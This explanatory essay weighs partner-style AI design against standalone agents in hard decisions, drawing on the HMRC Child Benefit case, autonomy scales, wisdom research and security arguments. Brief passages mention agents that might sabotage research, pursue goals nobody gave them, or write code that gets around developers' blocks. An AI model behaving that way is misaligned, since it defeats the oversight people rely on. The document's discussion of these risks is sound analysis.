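# Should AI systems be built as partners to people, with humans as the fallback in hard decisions?

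## What the question is: wisdom, hard decisions and degrees of autonomy

Human–AI decision-making is the division of judgement between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems in tasks such as assessing benefit claims, diagnosing patients, hiring staff and granting credit. Researchers disagree about how much of that judgement people should keep. Some favour partner design, in which developers build an AI system around the people who work with it, so that those people keep an active part in the judgement. Others favour the standalone agent, a system that pursues a task and makes its decisions without a person taking part. Systems that ask, advise or defer fall between the two. An AI system defers when it passes a decision to a person instead of making it, and that person is called the human fallback. Researchers disagree most about hard decisions, which calculation alone does not settle.

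### A claim the rules do not fit

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large-scale comparison of its Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find families who had left the country but kept claiming. The travel data were poor, and HMRC treated unused airline bookings as signs of emigration, The Detail, a Belfast news site, reported in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. One such booking belonged to a family whose child had a seizure at departure. Other families it wrongly flagged lived in Northern Ireland and had taken cheaper flights through Dublin, according to the same outlet's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

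HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in this first round. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* by the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog. Even so, HMRC put the scheme's return at 14 to 1, above the minimum of 3 to 1 that the government usually expects from such work, according to the NAO's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Gross savings were an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had first assumed, and staff had to handle over 22,500 calls from claimants.

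Matching two sets of records does not require AI. But an AI system in charge of the same claims would encounter the same family's case, and its developers would have to decide in advance what happens in such cases.

Under partner design, an official and the system work on the claim together. The system finds the booking and whatever else the agency holds. The official knows that people don't always take the trips they book, phones the family, and corrects the system so that it treats the next unused booking differently. A standalone agent would gather the evidence available to it, perhaps messaging the parents, and then stop or continue the payment without involving an official. An agent that defers would settle the ordinary claims itself and pass this one to an official.

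A system can defer to a person only if something marks the claim as odd, and in a travel database an unused booking may look just like a used one. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, gives the example of a welfare system. The system should spot claims outside its criteria, such as undocumented hardship or income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, and transfer them to a person. The same document lists the belief that systems will do this as a common false assumption about oversight.

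HMRC's own fix was simpler, and by November 2025 it no longer suspended payments without first checking the details with the parents, according to Working Families' *Response to Child Benefit payments stopped because of going on holiday* (2025). This brings a person into the decision, but that person is the claimant, not an official.

### What the partner view bundles together

Arguments for partner design tend to treat three claims as one. The first is that developers should design the system around the people who will do the work. The second is that people should teach the system by correcting it and showing it what a good decision looks like. The third is that a person should take over when a decision is too hard for the system.

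Any one of these can easily exist without the others. A benefits agency could spend a year designing a system with its caseworkers and then let it decide every application alone. It could train a system on twenty years of caseworkers' decisions and keep no caseworker for the difficult ones. Or it could buy a product that nobody at the agency helped train, and hire a few officials to handle the applications it cannot process. Evidence for one claim also does little to support the others. Caseworkers may teach a system very well and still be slow or careless when it passes them a case without warning.

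*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) lists the features an agent must have to count as human-centred. One of them is "no full autonomy", which means that people must always be able to intervene. This builds the requirement into the definition, though it needs an argument. The requirement is also weaker than a human fallback, because a person with the right to interrupt still has to notice that something is wrong.

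The idea of computers as partners, with humans as the fallback, goes back at least to 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. His model was the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food respectively. His evidence was thin, as he admitted. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He argued that machines could do most of that better. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also act as the fallback, since they would "handle the very-low-probability situations".

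Licklider did not think a human fallback was enough to make a partnership, though. He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for systems whose operators mainly do what engineers found infeasible to automate, which he said "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". The product with a few officials clearing up after it would be one of them. He also did not expect partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the brain at most of its work, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

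Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined the thing to be improved as "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology", which made training the person part of the engineering. One of his examples is an imaginary writing machine that copies passages out of old drafts. It saves some typing, but the larger gain comes when the writer begins to put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them afterwards. A test of the machine alone would miss that gain. Engelbart's framework is about where design should start, and it doesn't require the person to take over when the machine fails.

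### Practical wisdom

Much of the case for keeping people involved in decisions rests on the idea that they bring wisdom. In *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, Karlan and Allen (2022) want people and machines working together to aim for wisdom. They define practical wisdom as a suite of knowledge, understanding and skill for finding truths about a domain and making better decisions in it. They emphasise two components, breadth and awareness of limits. Breadth is the range of knowledge and skill that good judgement requires. Awareness of limits means knowing what one does not know and planning around it, and is part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own reasoning.

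Neither component is enough alone. Karlan and Allen give the example of a trivia champion who knows a great deal about one war but has nothing wise to say about it or about war in general. As for awareness of limits, an old theory, which some readers find in Plato's account of Socrates, holds that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) rejects this theory because many people believe they are not wise and are right. The machine equivalent would be a benefits system that never oversteps but is useless because it passes every claim to an official.

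This is a modest notion of wisdom. Aristotle held that a practically wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, and many philosophers think that wisdom requires knowing the right thing to do. Karlan and Allen take no position on how much ethics wisdom must include. They also treat it as a set of components that people have to different degrees in different domains, whereas many philosophers have treated it as an ideal that hardly anyone reaches. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objects that nobody can measure the components of wisdom without first having an account of what wisdom is. Karlan and Allen reply that wisdom is nothing more than its components, which will not persuade anyone who shares Swartwood's worry. The modest notion has one clear advantage for AI, which is that developers can test a system for breadth and for awareness of its limits, although a system could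 pass both tests and still serve bad ends.

### What makes a decision hard

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, approach wisdom by asking what it is for. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", they write, because every problem would have a correct answer and the world would supply the information for finding it. Wisdom is for intractable problems, the ones that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. A problem can be intractable in seven ways:

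- Incommensurable values: two things matter and no single scale measures both. Willa, whose children are fighting about money, must weigh the money against their bond as siblings.
- Transformative outcomes: the result changes what the chooser wants. Someone who never cared for children may feel otherwise after having one.
- Radical uncertainty: nobody can list the possible outcomes. Ron, a political consultant, has to plan for an election he might lose in ways he has not thought of.
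- Chaos: small differences at the start grow into large ones. Nobody can forecast the weather for one particular afternoon next year.
- Change over time: the process itself shifts, so that past frequencies mislead. Fraudsters drop a trick once inspectors have learned to catch it.
- Unfamiliar cases: the situation lies far outside experience. Daphne, a leading cardiologist, meets symptoms she does not understand.
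- Infeasible computation: a best answer exists, but finding it would take resources that nobody has. Perfect play in chess is the usual example.

Willa, Ron and Daphne come from the article. Johnson and colleagues sort the seven kinds of hard decision by what is missing. With incommensurable values and transformative outcomes, the goal is unclear. With radical uncertainty, chaos, change over time and unfamiliar cases, nobody can assign the probabilities. With infeasible computation, working out the answer would take too much computing. The categories overlap, since a new kind of fraud is both an unfamiliar case and a change over time. The list is a proposal in an opinion article and is not based on an experiment, but it gives "hard decision" a definite meaning.

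The question leaves open for whom the decision is hard. Willa's case would be hard for anybody. Daphne found her patient's case hard, but a junior colleague knew the patient's history better than she did, so she asked him and adopted his view.

A human fallback serves a different purpose in each of these two situations. The claim from the family with the unused booking is hard only for the machine. An official can phone them and learn within minutes that they never left. Because the claim has a right answer, an auditor can later count how often officials got such claims right. Now suppose the agency has a hardship fund with enough money for only one of two families, one about to lose its home and the other caring for a very sick child. The official has no better method of choosing than the machine, but she has the authority to choose, can give reasons that the losing family can dispute, and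 is a named person they can complain to. A measure of accuracy will not capture any of these contributions.

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that developers design machines to recognise choices that are hard for anyone and bring in a person. She reserves the term "hard choice" for options that are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them and neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Choosing between becoming a physician and an architect may be such a choice. Her category is much narrower than the list of seven. Chang thinks that when a choice is merely uncertain, or the options cannot be compared at all, nothing in the options themselves forbids flipping a coin, whereas in a hard choice something does. So in her view several items on the list give no special reason to call for a human, while Johnson and colleagues think these are exactly the cases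 that need wisdom.

Some decisions are harder for the person than for the machine, and a human fallback may make them worse. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out that when information is too complex for the user to understand, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

### Degrees of autonomy

Two phrases commonly describe the person's role. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, according to an EU expert group's definition that the research handbook *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats. A human on the loop watches the system run and can stop it. In Chang's example of weapons, a person in the loop must start the attack, while a person on the loop can abort it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* accept both as means of oversight, along with "human-in-command", in which a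 person controls whether and how the system is used. Usage of these terms varies, and *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces their history and proposes a new scale to replace them.

Phrases like "in the loop" describe a person's position but not what the person does there. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. The officers kept the final decision, so they were in the loop, but according to the EDPS, in practice they frequently followed the score.

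Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, they imagine the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same request at each level: to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

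| Role of the user | Who does what | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code while the user does the research |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both act; the user can take over the agent's work at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis |
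| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user can pause it and request changes |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The agent asks for a password, and for a yes or no to the report format it has picked |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs or switch it off | A finished report arrives, with analysis and figures |

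Partner design best fits the user's role as collaborator, and it fits the consultant role fairly well. A standalone agent leaves its user as an observer. Deferral is closest to the approver role, but the match is loose because an approver often just confirms the agent's choice, while a human fallback has to make the choice. Users also soon lose the power to take over as agents become more autonomous. A collaborator has that power, a consultant may not, and an observer can only switch the agent off. A developer who wants a human fallback in a highly autonomous agent therefore has to build one in.

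Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and to the later levels of driving automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to call on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme it is a person whom the agent consults.

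The two scales also differ on what autonomy depends on. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities grow. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a very able agent can ask before each step and a weak one can do simple sums unattended. If autonomy follows capability, the choice between partner and standalone agent matters only during Licklider's interim, until machines improve. But if developers decide how much autonomy to allow, they will still face that choice with better machines, because an agency could have reasons to want an official in the decision even when the system no longer needs one.

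None of the five roles covers people who are affected by a decision but didn't request it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the Child Benefit case would be HMRC. The family whose child had the seizure requested nothing from the system and could not have paused it, though they were the ones who knew they had never left.

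## The case for designing AI around the people who work with it

Most arguments for partner design are about the user, such as an HMRC official who has to decide whether to stop a payment. The quality of that decision depends partly on what the official knows about the system. Officials can make bad decisions with an accurate system if they accept its few errors, and they can still find a mediocre one useful if they know which of its outputs to ignore.

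### Wisdom in the use of machines

Karlan and Allen therefore look for practical wisdom in how a person and a machine work together, not in the machine alone. Their argument begins with two weaknesses of deep neural networks, systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. These networks are brittle. One that sorts photographs very well may confidently label a panda a gibbon after someone alters the image too slightly for a person to notice. They are also opaque. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network, and often even its programmers cannot tell which information it used to reach an answer.

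Karlan and Allen think it would be an overreaction to keep such networks away from important decisions, even though doing so would avoid both problems. Some decisions in fast-moving financial markets are impossible without an algorithm, and elsewhere the networks find patterns that no person could. They would rather have users who know when to rely on the output. Suppose a bank's network recommends whom to lend to and is prone to rejecting minority applicants unfairly. A loan officer who knows this will take a second look when the network rejects a minority applicant. Hiding applicants' race from the network wouldn't solve the problem, because the network can usually construct a substitute for race from the rest of the data.

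Karlan and Allen want users like the loan officer to look for such failures themselves by testing the system on difficult cases. Nobody should do this with real applicants, so engineers would have to build low-risk workspaces that are realistic enough to teach something. At HMRC, staff could have checked the travel data for a few hundred families whose whereabouts they already knew, to find out how often an unused booking meant that a family had emigrated. Explanations also help users learn a system's limits if non-specialists can use them, but a loan officer would learn nothing from a live display of every number in the network.

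Karlan and Allen argue that designers, programmers and marketers need wisdom as well as users. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Its designers either didn't know what people write on Twitter or hadn't thought about how it would affect the chatbot. Programmers should test their code in the situations users will face. Marketers also share responsibility, because advertising an AI system as safe suggests that safety comes with the product, when it also depends on how people use it. Karlan and Allen admit that franker advertising is not in companies' interest and conclude that regulators should require it. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, as an example of failure at several of these stages.

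The proposal is plausible but untested. Karlan and Allen report no experiment showing that time in a workspace improves later decisions, and they leave psychologists to test whether the skill transfers. The panda example also makes the user's task look easier than it is. Anyone can see that the animal is a panda, but a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay. To overrule the network with good reason, she needs another source of information, such as a document or a phone call. Without one, she may know to be careful because the system sometimes fails, but she still won't know what to decide.

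### What has changed since 2022

Some of Karlan and Allen's premises are based on the neural networks of 2022. One of their examples of brittleness, that language models such as GPT-3 wrote worse as their texts grew longer, is no longer useful. They also doubted that machines would soon make better decisions than people, and observed that in most cases where an algorithm was used, a person still made the decision based on its output. An AI agent may now take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, so a user who wants to know where it fails has to examine its process and not just an output label.

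AI systems are still opaque, and they still have trouble recognizing their limits. *Toward Collaborative AI* (Rathnayake, 2026) finds the same pattern of failure across six fields, including software, healthcare and finance. Agents carry out tasks competently but often struggle to tell when to pause, change strategy or involve a person.

Progress has also made it harder for users to learn a system's limits. Users soon discover where a system fails if it fails in one case out of five, but if it fails in one out of a thousand, they may never see a failure in the workspace and have good reason to stop looking. Developers also replace their models often, so what an official learns about a system may be wrong within months. Officials would have to use the workspace as a regular part of their job, which would cost far more than a training course.

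### Thought partners

While Karlan and Allen concentrate on what people need to know about machines, *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) addresses what machines need to know about people. Collins and colleagues want AI systems to be "thought partners" that meet three requirements. The system should understand the user, including their goals, mistaken beliefs and limited time. The user should be able to understand the system. Both should work from a shared and accurate picture of the task.

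Collins and colleagues want developers to build all this in deliberately, though training on ever more text might produce it by accident. Their thought partner would have explicit models of the person, the task and the world, and would reason from them. One of their examples is WatChat, which answers programmers who ask why a program gave a surprising result. It first works out which misconception led the programmer to expect something else. To do this, it represents each possible misconception as a small program with a bug in it and looks for the bug that best explains the surprise. It then gives an explanation that corrects that misconception.

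Another system, CLIPS, treats the person as a partner in a joint plan, and infers the plan and its goal from the person's words and actions. It relies on Bayes' rule, which for this purpose reads:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a person has a particular goal, given their words and actions, is proportional to how likely the goal was beforehand multiplied by how likely those words and actions would be if they had that goal. A language model estimates how likely the words are. Suppose a cook asks for help with the vegetables "while I knead the dough". If pizza and soup seemed equally likely before, and the request is nine times as likely from someone making pizza, the probability of pizza rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and CLIPS can start on the tomatoes. Because such a system works with probabilities instead of a single guess, it can also recognise when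 a request is ambiguous.

There are few possible goals in a kitchen, though, and a limited number of ways to misunderstand a programming language. Collins and colleagues write that in medicine, no system yet meets their requirements. In hard decisions, the goal itself may also be unclear. Willa has not decided how to weigh the money against her children's bond, so a machine has no goal to infer. A thought partner might help her form one, but that differs from working out what she already wants, and it gives the machine more influence over her.

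The requirements have held up better than the method. In 2024, Collins and colleagues noted that GitHub Copilot, a popular programming assistant, specialised in suggesting lines of code. Coding agents now plan, write and explain whole programs, and developers achieved this mainly by training larger language models, without building a separate model of the programmer. An explicit model may still be easier to inspect and correct than one inside a neural network.

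Collins and colleagues warn that people can also use a good model of the user to mislead, watch or manipulate that user, and that a partner may seem to be on the user's side while serving someone more powerful. They also worry about over-reliance, and look for part of the remedy in rules for how the AI system is used. For example, a hospital could decide whether the doctor or the AI makes the first diagnosis, and send patients' questions elsewhere when a doctor is overloaded or has begun to accept whatever the AI proposes.

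### Advisers, cyborgs and control

People who work on AI safety have a different motive for partnership. They fear that a capable agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it, so they want AI to help people think but leave the actions to them. The researcher Chris Leong proposes wise AI advisers that would work this way.

Leong's *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways to train AI to give wise advice. Developers could have people rate the AI's advice for wisdom, or try to discover the principles of wisdom and train the AI to apply them. They could also let it choose from a fixed stock of wise sayings, or train several models, each to imitate one person they consider wise. Leong favours imitation, though he calls his assessments "hot-takes". Years may pass before anyone can tell whether advice was wise, so he expects training on people's ratings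 to reward advice that merely pleases the raters. An imitation is easier to check, because the developers can ask the person whether she would say that or, if she is dead, test the model on writings of hers that they kept out of the training data. Leong also expects users to stay more alert when several imitated advisers disagree than when a single AI is labelled "wise".

Such checks can show that the model resembles the person, but not that the person would be right about a new problem. Somebody also has to choose whom the model imitates. Leong accepts this, and replies that a company that trains its AI on ratings makes an equally subjective but less visible choice.

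His more ambitious idea is a "wisdom explosion". Many researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong imagines a similar process in a system of people and AIs, within one organisation or several that cooperate. The wiser such a group is, the better it can tell good advice from bad and notice which of its assumptions to question, and this makes it wiser still. Leong thinks this would be safer than an intelligence explosion because reckless people are less likely to want wisdom and would be worse at producing it, since their own judgement is part of the system. But the same process could also make a group less wise, because a group that mistakes bad advice for good will choose worse advisers and grow more sure of itself. Leong grants that a group probably needs some minimum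 of wisdom to begin with, but offers no way for it to find out whether it has enough.

In 2023 other AI safety researchers proposed combining person and machine more closely, an approach they called cyborgism. It relied on base models, which are language models trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. A base model has no aim of its own and its text tends to wander, so the person does all the steering. They use a tool that displays many continuations as the branches of a tree, cut off the bad ones and carry on from the best. The researchers saw the lack of aims as a reason to use base models. Developers usually treat it as a defect to fix, but the researchers thought that fixing it would produce the kind of agent they feared.

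One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who is part of a cyborg remains in control of it. A supporter agreed that the question was important but asked whether it was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a human in the loop. The supporter said the aim was to find designs that leave the person fully in control, which delegating to an agent does not do. This reply restates the aim but doesn't provide a way to tell whether a design achieves it. Another reader, who liked the proposal, pointed out that the model's suggestions also steer the person, because each one already leads in some direction. Someone who spends hours choosing among them could end up somewhere she would never have chosen at the start, even though she made every choice herself.

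Other readers raised the issue of speed, citing Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a machine instantly does a share *p* of the work and a person does the rest at the old pace, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. With half of the work automated, the limit is twice the old speed, and with 90 per cent it is ten times. This limit applies to every design that keeps a person working on each task, including those of Collins and colleagues.

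Developers have since turned language models into agents, which the cyborgists hoped to avoid. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* (2026), a more recent AI safety agenda, takes this as given. It describes a near future in which swarms of agents do research for days or weeks at a time. People who once chose every paragraph would instead direct these swarms, and the agenda asks how they can do so when the agents may lack good judgement or even sabotage the work.

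### Agents that show their working

A person can guide an agent only if the agent reveals some of what it is doing. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) make this part of a research agenda for agents that collaborate with people. They argue that most AI research treats the automation of all human work as the natural course of the technology, and so neglects the technical problems that collaboration raises. They do not oppose automation itself.

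Most agents today are what Unger and Narayanan call black boxes, which developers judge by the final output. A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and half-finished work, so that a person could step in at any stage. The main obstacle is a lack of data on how people do their work. A model that has learned from a thousand Renaissance paintings, but from none of the sketches and revisions behind them, may produce a picture in that style but can't take anyone through the steps of painting it. Unger and Narayanan call records of these steps process traces. Programmers have left huge public archives of every change to their code, but law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable records.

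Unger and Narayanan illustrate the point by imagining a world without open-source software, where coding agents would have had to learn to produce compiled programs directly, as strings of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. Programmers could run these programs but could not sensibly revise them. Unger and Narayanan think that programmers would find such agents dystopian and that the agents would replace them. Agents that write source code extend what programmers can do by giving them something to read and change. In their view, most other professions still lack an equivalent of source code, and white-box agents would supply it.

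The comparison is instructive but incomplete. Programmers can quickly test code by running it, but a lawyer who reads an agent's reasoning about a contract has no such test. Readable work does not protect people from replacement either, since the archives that make code easy to follow also made coding agents easy to train. Unger and Narayanan observe that companies such as Mercor and Meta are already collecting process traces from other occupations, often to automate them. An agent trained to show its steps may also produce steps that look sensible but had little to do with its answer.

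The agenda also calls for faster agents. Unger and Narayanan write that if one of two colleagues left the room for 20 minutes after every question, the two would no longer be having a conversation, and at best one would be delegating to the other. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, a slow agent moves its user from collaborator towards approver, even if its designers intended otherwise.

Some experimental evidence supports showing people more of an agent's process. An agent with a loosely worded task makes many choices that the user never hears about, and it can't stop to ask about all of them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Weld, 2026) tested the effect of showing people the alternatives after the agent had finished, in a data analysis study with 48 participants. Participants rarely thought of other approaches on their own, and seeing the paths not taken made them less likely to rely on the agent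 uncritically. This is encouraging for white-box agents, although relying less on an agent does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. He thinks scales of autonomy, going back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, wrongly suggest that people lose control as machines do more. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person's face on the screen.

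His most detailed example is a pump that gives pain medication to hospital patients, for which he sketches four designs:

| | Little control for the patient | Much control for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Little automation | A drip delivers a fixed dose | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes prevents overdoses |
| Much automation | The machine varies the dose using the time of day, activity and body sensors | The patient squeezes the trigger, the machine adapts the dose to the patient and the illness, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of pumps |

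Shneiderman prefers the design in the bottom right corner. The patient's control is valuable there because sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. But he doesn't want high human control everywhere, since an airbag has to open before anyone could approve it. He doesn't want high automation everywhere either, since people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Too much automation or too much human control is dangerous. Boeing left an automatic system out of the manual for its 737 MAX and did not train pilots to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed. To guard against too much human control, aircraft have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents the framework in much the same form and emphasises that the right mix depends on the context.

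The examples show that high automation and high control can coexist. But they are mostly devices whose users know what they want and see at once whether they have got it. A passenger in a lift, another of Shneiderman's examples, already knows which floor she wants, while an official with money for only one of two desperate families must first work out what to aim for, which is the hard part. Shneiderman places complex and poorly understood tasks at the frontier of research. He also notes that nobody yet has an objective measure of human control, which makes it hard to prove that a design provides much of it. He leaves two problems open. People lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do.

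Shneiderman would also reject the word "partner". He thinks that designers who see computers as teammates neglect what computers do differently from people, and that it should be clear that humans are responsible. Collins and colleagues, who like the word "partner", concede that "teammate" implies an equal footing. Terry (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that several teams in a large technology company had received as a teammate. The agent disrupted their unspoken rules for working together, and people had to renegotiate whom to trust and who was in charge of what. The study did not compare it with the same agent under another name, so the label may not have caused the disruption. In any case, partner design does not require the machine to be a colleague. Shneiderman's pain pump would qualify because it is built around the patient.

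### The argument against full autonomy

Shneiderman allows full machine control where it suits the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building fully autonomous agents at all. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it decides which tools to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether to carry on. A fully autonomous agent, the fifth level, writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

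They draw the line there because developers determine what code the agent can use at the four lower levels, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may get around that block in a way the developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim more broadly that risks to people grow with every step towards autonomy. To support this, they collected statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. This method gives the direction of each effect but not its size. They also say that agents become more useful as autonomy grows, which fits poorly with their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They could reply that agents just below full autonomy already provide most of the benefit, but they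 do not have the measurements to show this.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. This is good evidence for keeping people in such decisions, as long as they have time and a second source to consult. Staff with only the faulty display could not have done better than the computer.

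Coding agents that write and run their own programs have become ordinary products since the paper appeared. Whether Mitchell and colleagues would ban them depends on how the agents are constrained. An agent that can run its code only inside a sealed test environment is not fully autonomous by their definition, as long as the code cannot get out. The paper also supports partner design less than its title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues call for "some level of human control", and an agent that works alone for a week and then asks a person for a yes or no would meet that condition.

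### What the case assumes

The case for partner design depends on people having something to add. The patient knows how much it hurts, and the official can phone the family. If a system has all its user's information and uses it better, better decisions are no longer a reason to keep the user involved. Partnership would then need another defence, such as the official's authority to choose between two families, and most of these authors say little about that.

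People must also use what designers offer them. Weld's participants considered other approaches when they saw them on a screen, but seldom otherwise. An agency that gives its officials a white-box agent and 200 cases a day shouldn't expect them to read the agent's intermediate steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, people's ability to do so may also decline.

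Much of the case also assumes that the person regularly works with the system. A user learns a system's limits by working with it, and a thought partner needs to observe its user. The arguments therefore apply best to an official who handles claims with the system every day, and much less to a human fallback who sees one difficult claim a month and has not followed the rest.

Somebody has to pay for workspaces, readable agents and the hours people spend with them. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses are coming to favour collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. But they also say economic incentives are one reason AI research leans towards automation.

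## The case for agents that decide alone

Supporters of standalone agents have arguments besides economic incentives. Some security managers say that people are too slow to supervise agents. Other supporters argue that people make a good machine's decisions worse, that a machine could act ethically for its own reasons, or that full automation will prevail whatever designers prefer. These arguments justify different amounts of autonomy, so an agency can accept one without accepting the rest.

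### Speed and scale

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, several speakers argued against having a person approve everything an AI agent does, as Witts reported in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (2026). Francis deSousa of Google Cloud said that attackers who broke into one computer used to need more than ten minutes to reach others on the network, and now need less than 30 seconds. At that speed, an attack may spread before the person who must approve the response has read the alert. DeSousa concluded that only AI can defend against an attack by AI.

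The number of actions is as much of a problem as their speed. *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) predicted that companies would soon deploy agents by the thousands. If a company has 1,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, they take 60,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 500 reviewers. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, doubted that people would do this job well. She said that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and that checking off an AI's actions would be boring.

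Smith wants people "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the agents instead of approving each decision. PayPal's head of security, Shaun Khalfan, described such a system at his company, in which simple agents each carry out one narrow task and report to a central agent while a person oversees the whole process from a console. PayPal leaves people out altogether only in some cases, where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern of activity is harmful.

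Some of the conference speakers work for companies that sell AI, including Google and OpenAI, but PayPal and Vodafone mainly use it, and the arithmetic holds whoever presents it. A person cannot approve every action, but could still approve the risky ones, because most of what an agent does is trivial. If one action in 1,000 is risky, the company with 1,000 agents has 60 risky actions an hour, and one reviewer could spend a minute on each. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes an emerging practice like this, where an agent must stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, releases code or opens sensitive data. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at another security conference in August also wanted human oversight of high-risk actions, along with permissions that limit each agent to its task.

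This reply depends on sorting the actions correctly, and nobody at HMRC would have listed an unused airline booking as a dangerous event. A company also has to be very confident in the sorting before it can leave people out of the decisions. If a rule is right 99.9 per cent of the time and is applied to a million payments a day, it will get about 1,000 of them wrong.

If an attack is over in 30 seconds, a person on the loop is also too slow to stop a defending agent that makes a mistake at the same speed. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour, which is 120 times as long as the attack. When agents act this fast, people control them mainly through limits set beforehand, such as which accounts an agent may touch and how much it may spend.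 These limits are valuable, but they are not a human fallback, because nobody takes over the decision.

### If the machine decides better

Faster reviewers would solve the problem of scale but could still do harm. If a machine makes better decisions than a person, reviewers who can change its decisions can make them worse.

Suppose a benefits system decides whether people are eligible and gets 95 claims in 100 right. An official overrides ten of its decisions. If she chooses the ten at random, she will on average correct half an error and spoil nine and a half good decisions, which brings the total down to 86. Even if she finds all five errors, her other five overrides will turn right decisions into wrong ones, and the total will still be 95. For any yes-or-no decision, the effect of her overrides is

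change in accuracy = *o* × (2*q* − 1)

where *o* is the share of decisions she overrides and *q* is the share of those overrides in which the machine was wrong. She improves on the machine only if *q* is more than one half. This becomes harder as machines improve, because she has to find fewer errors among more correct decisions.

She may also make systematic mistakes, such as being more lenient with claimants who write well or complain loudly, and a colleague might decide the same claim differently. A fixed rule treats identical claims the same way, although it can be unfair to the same group every time.

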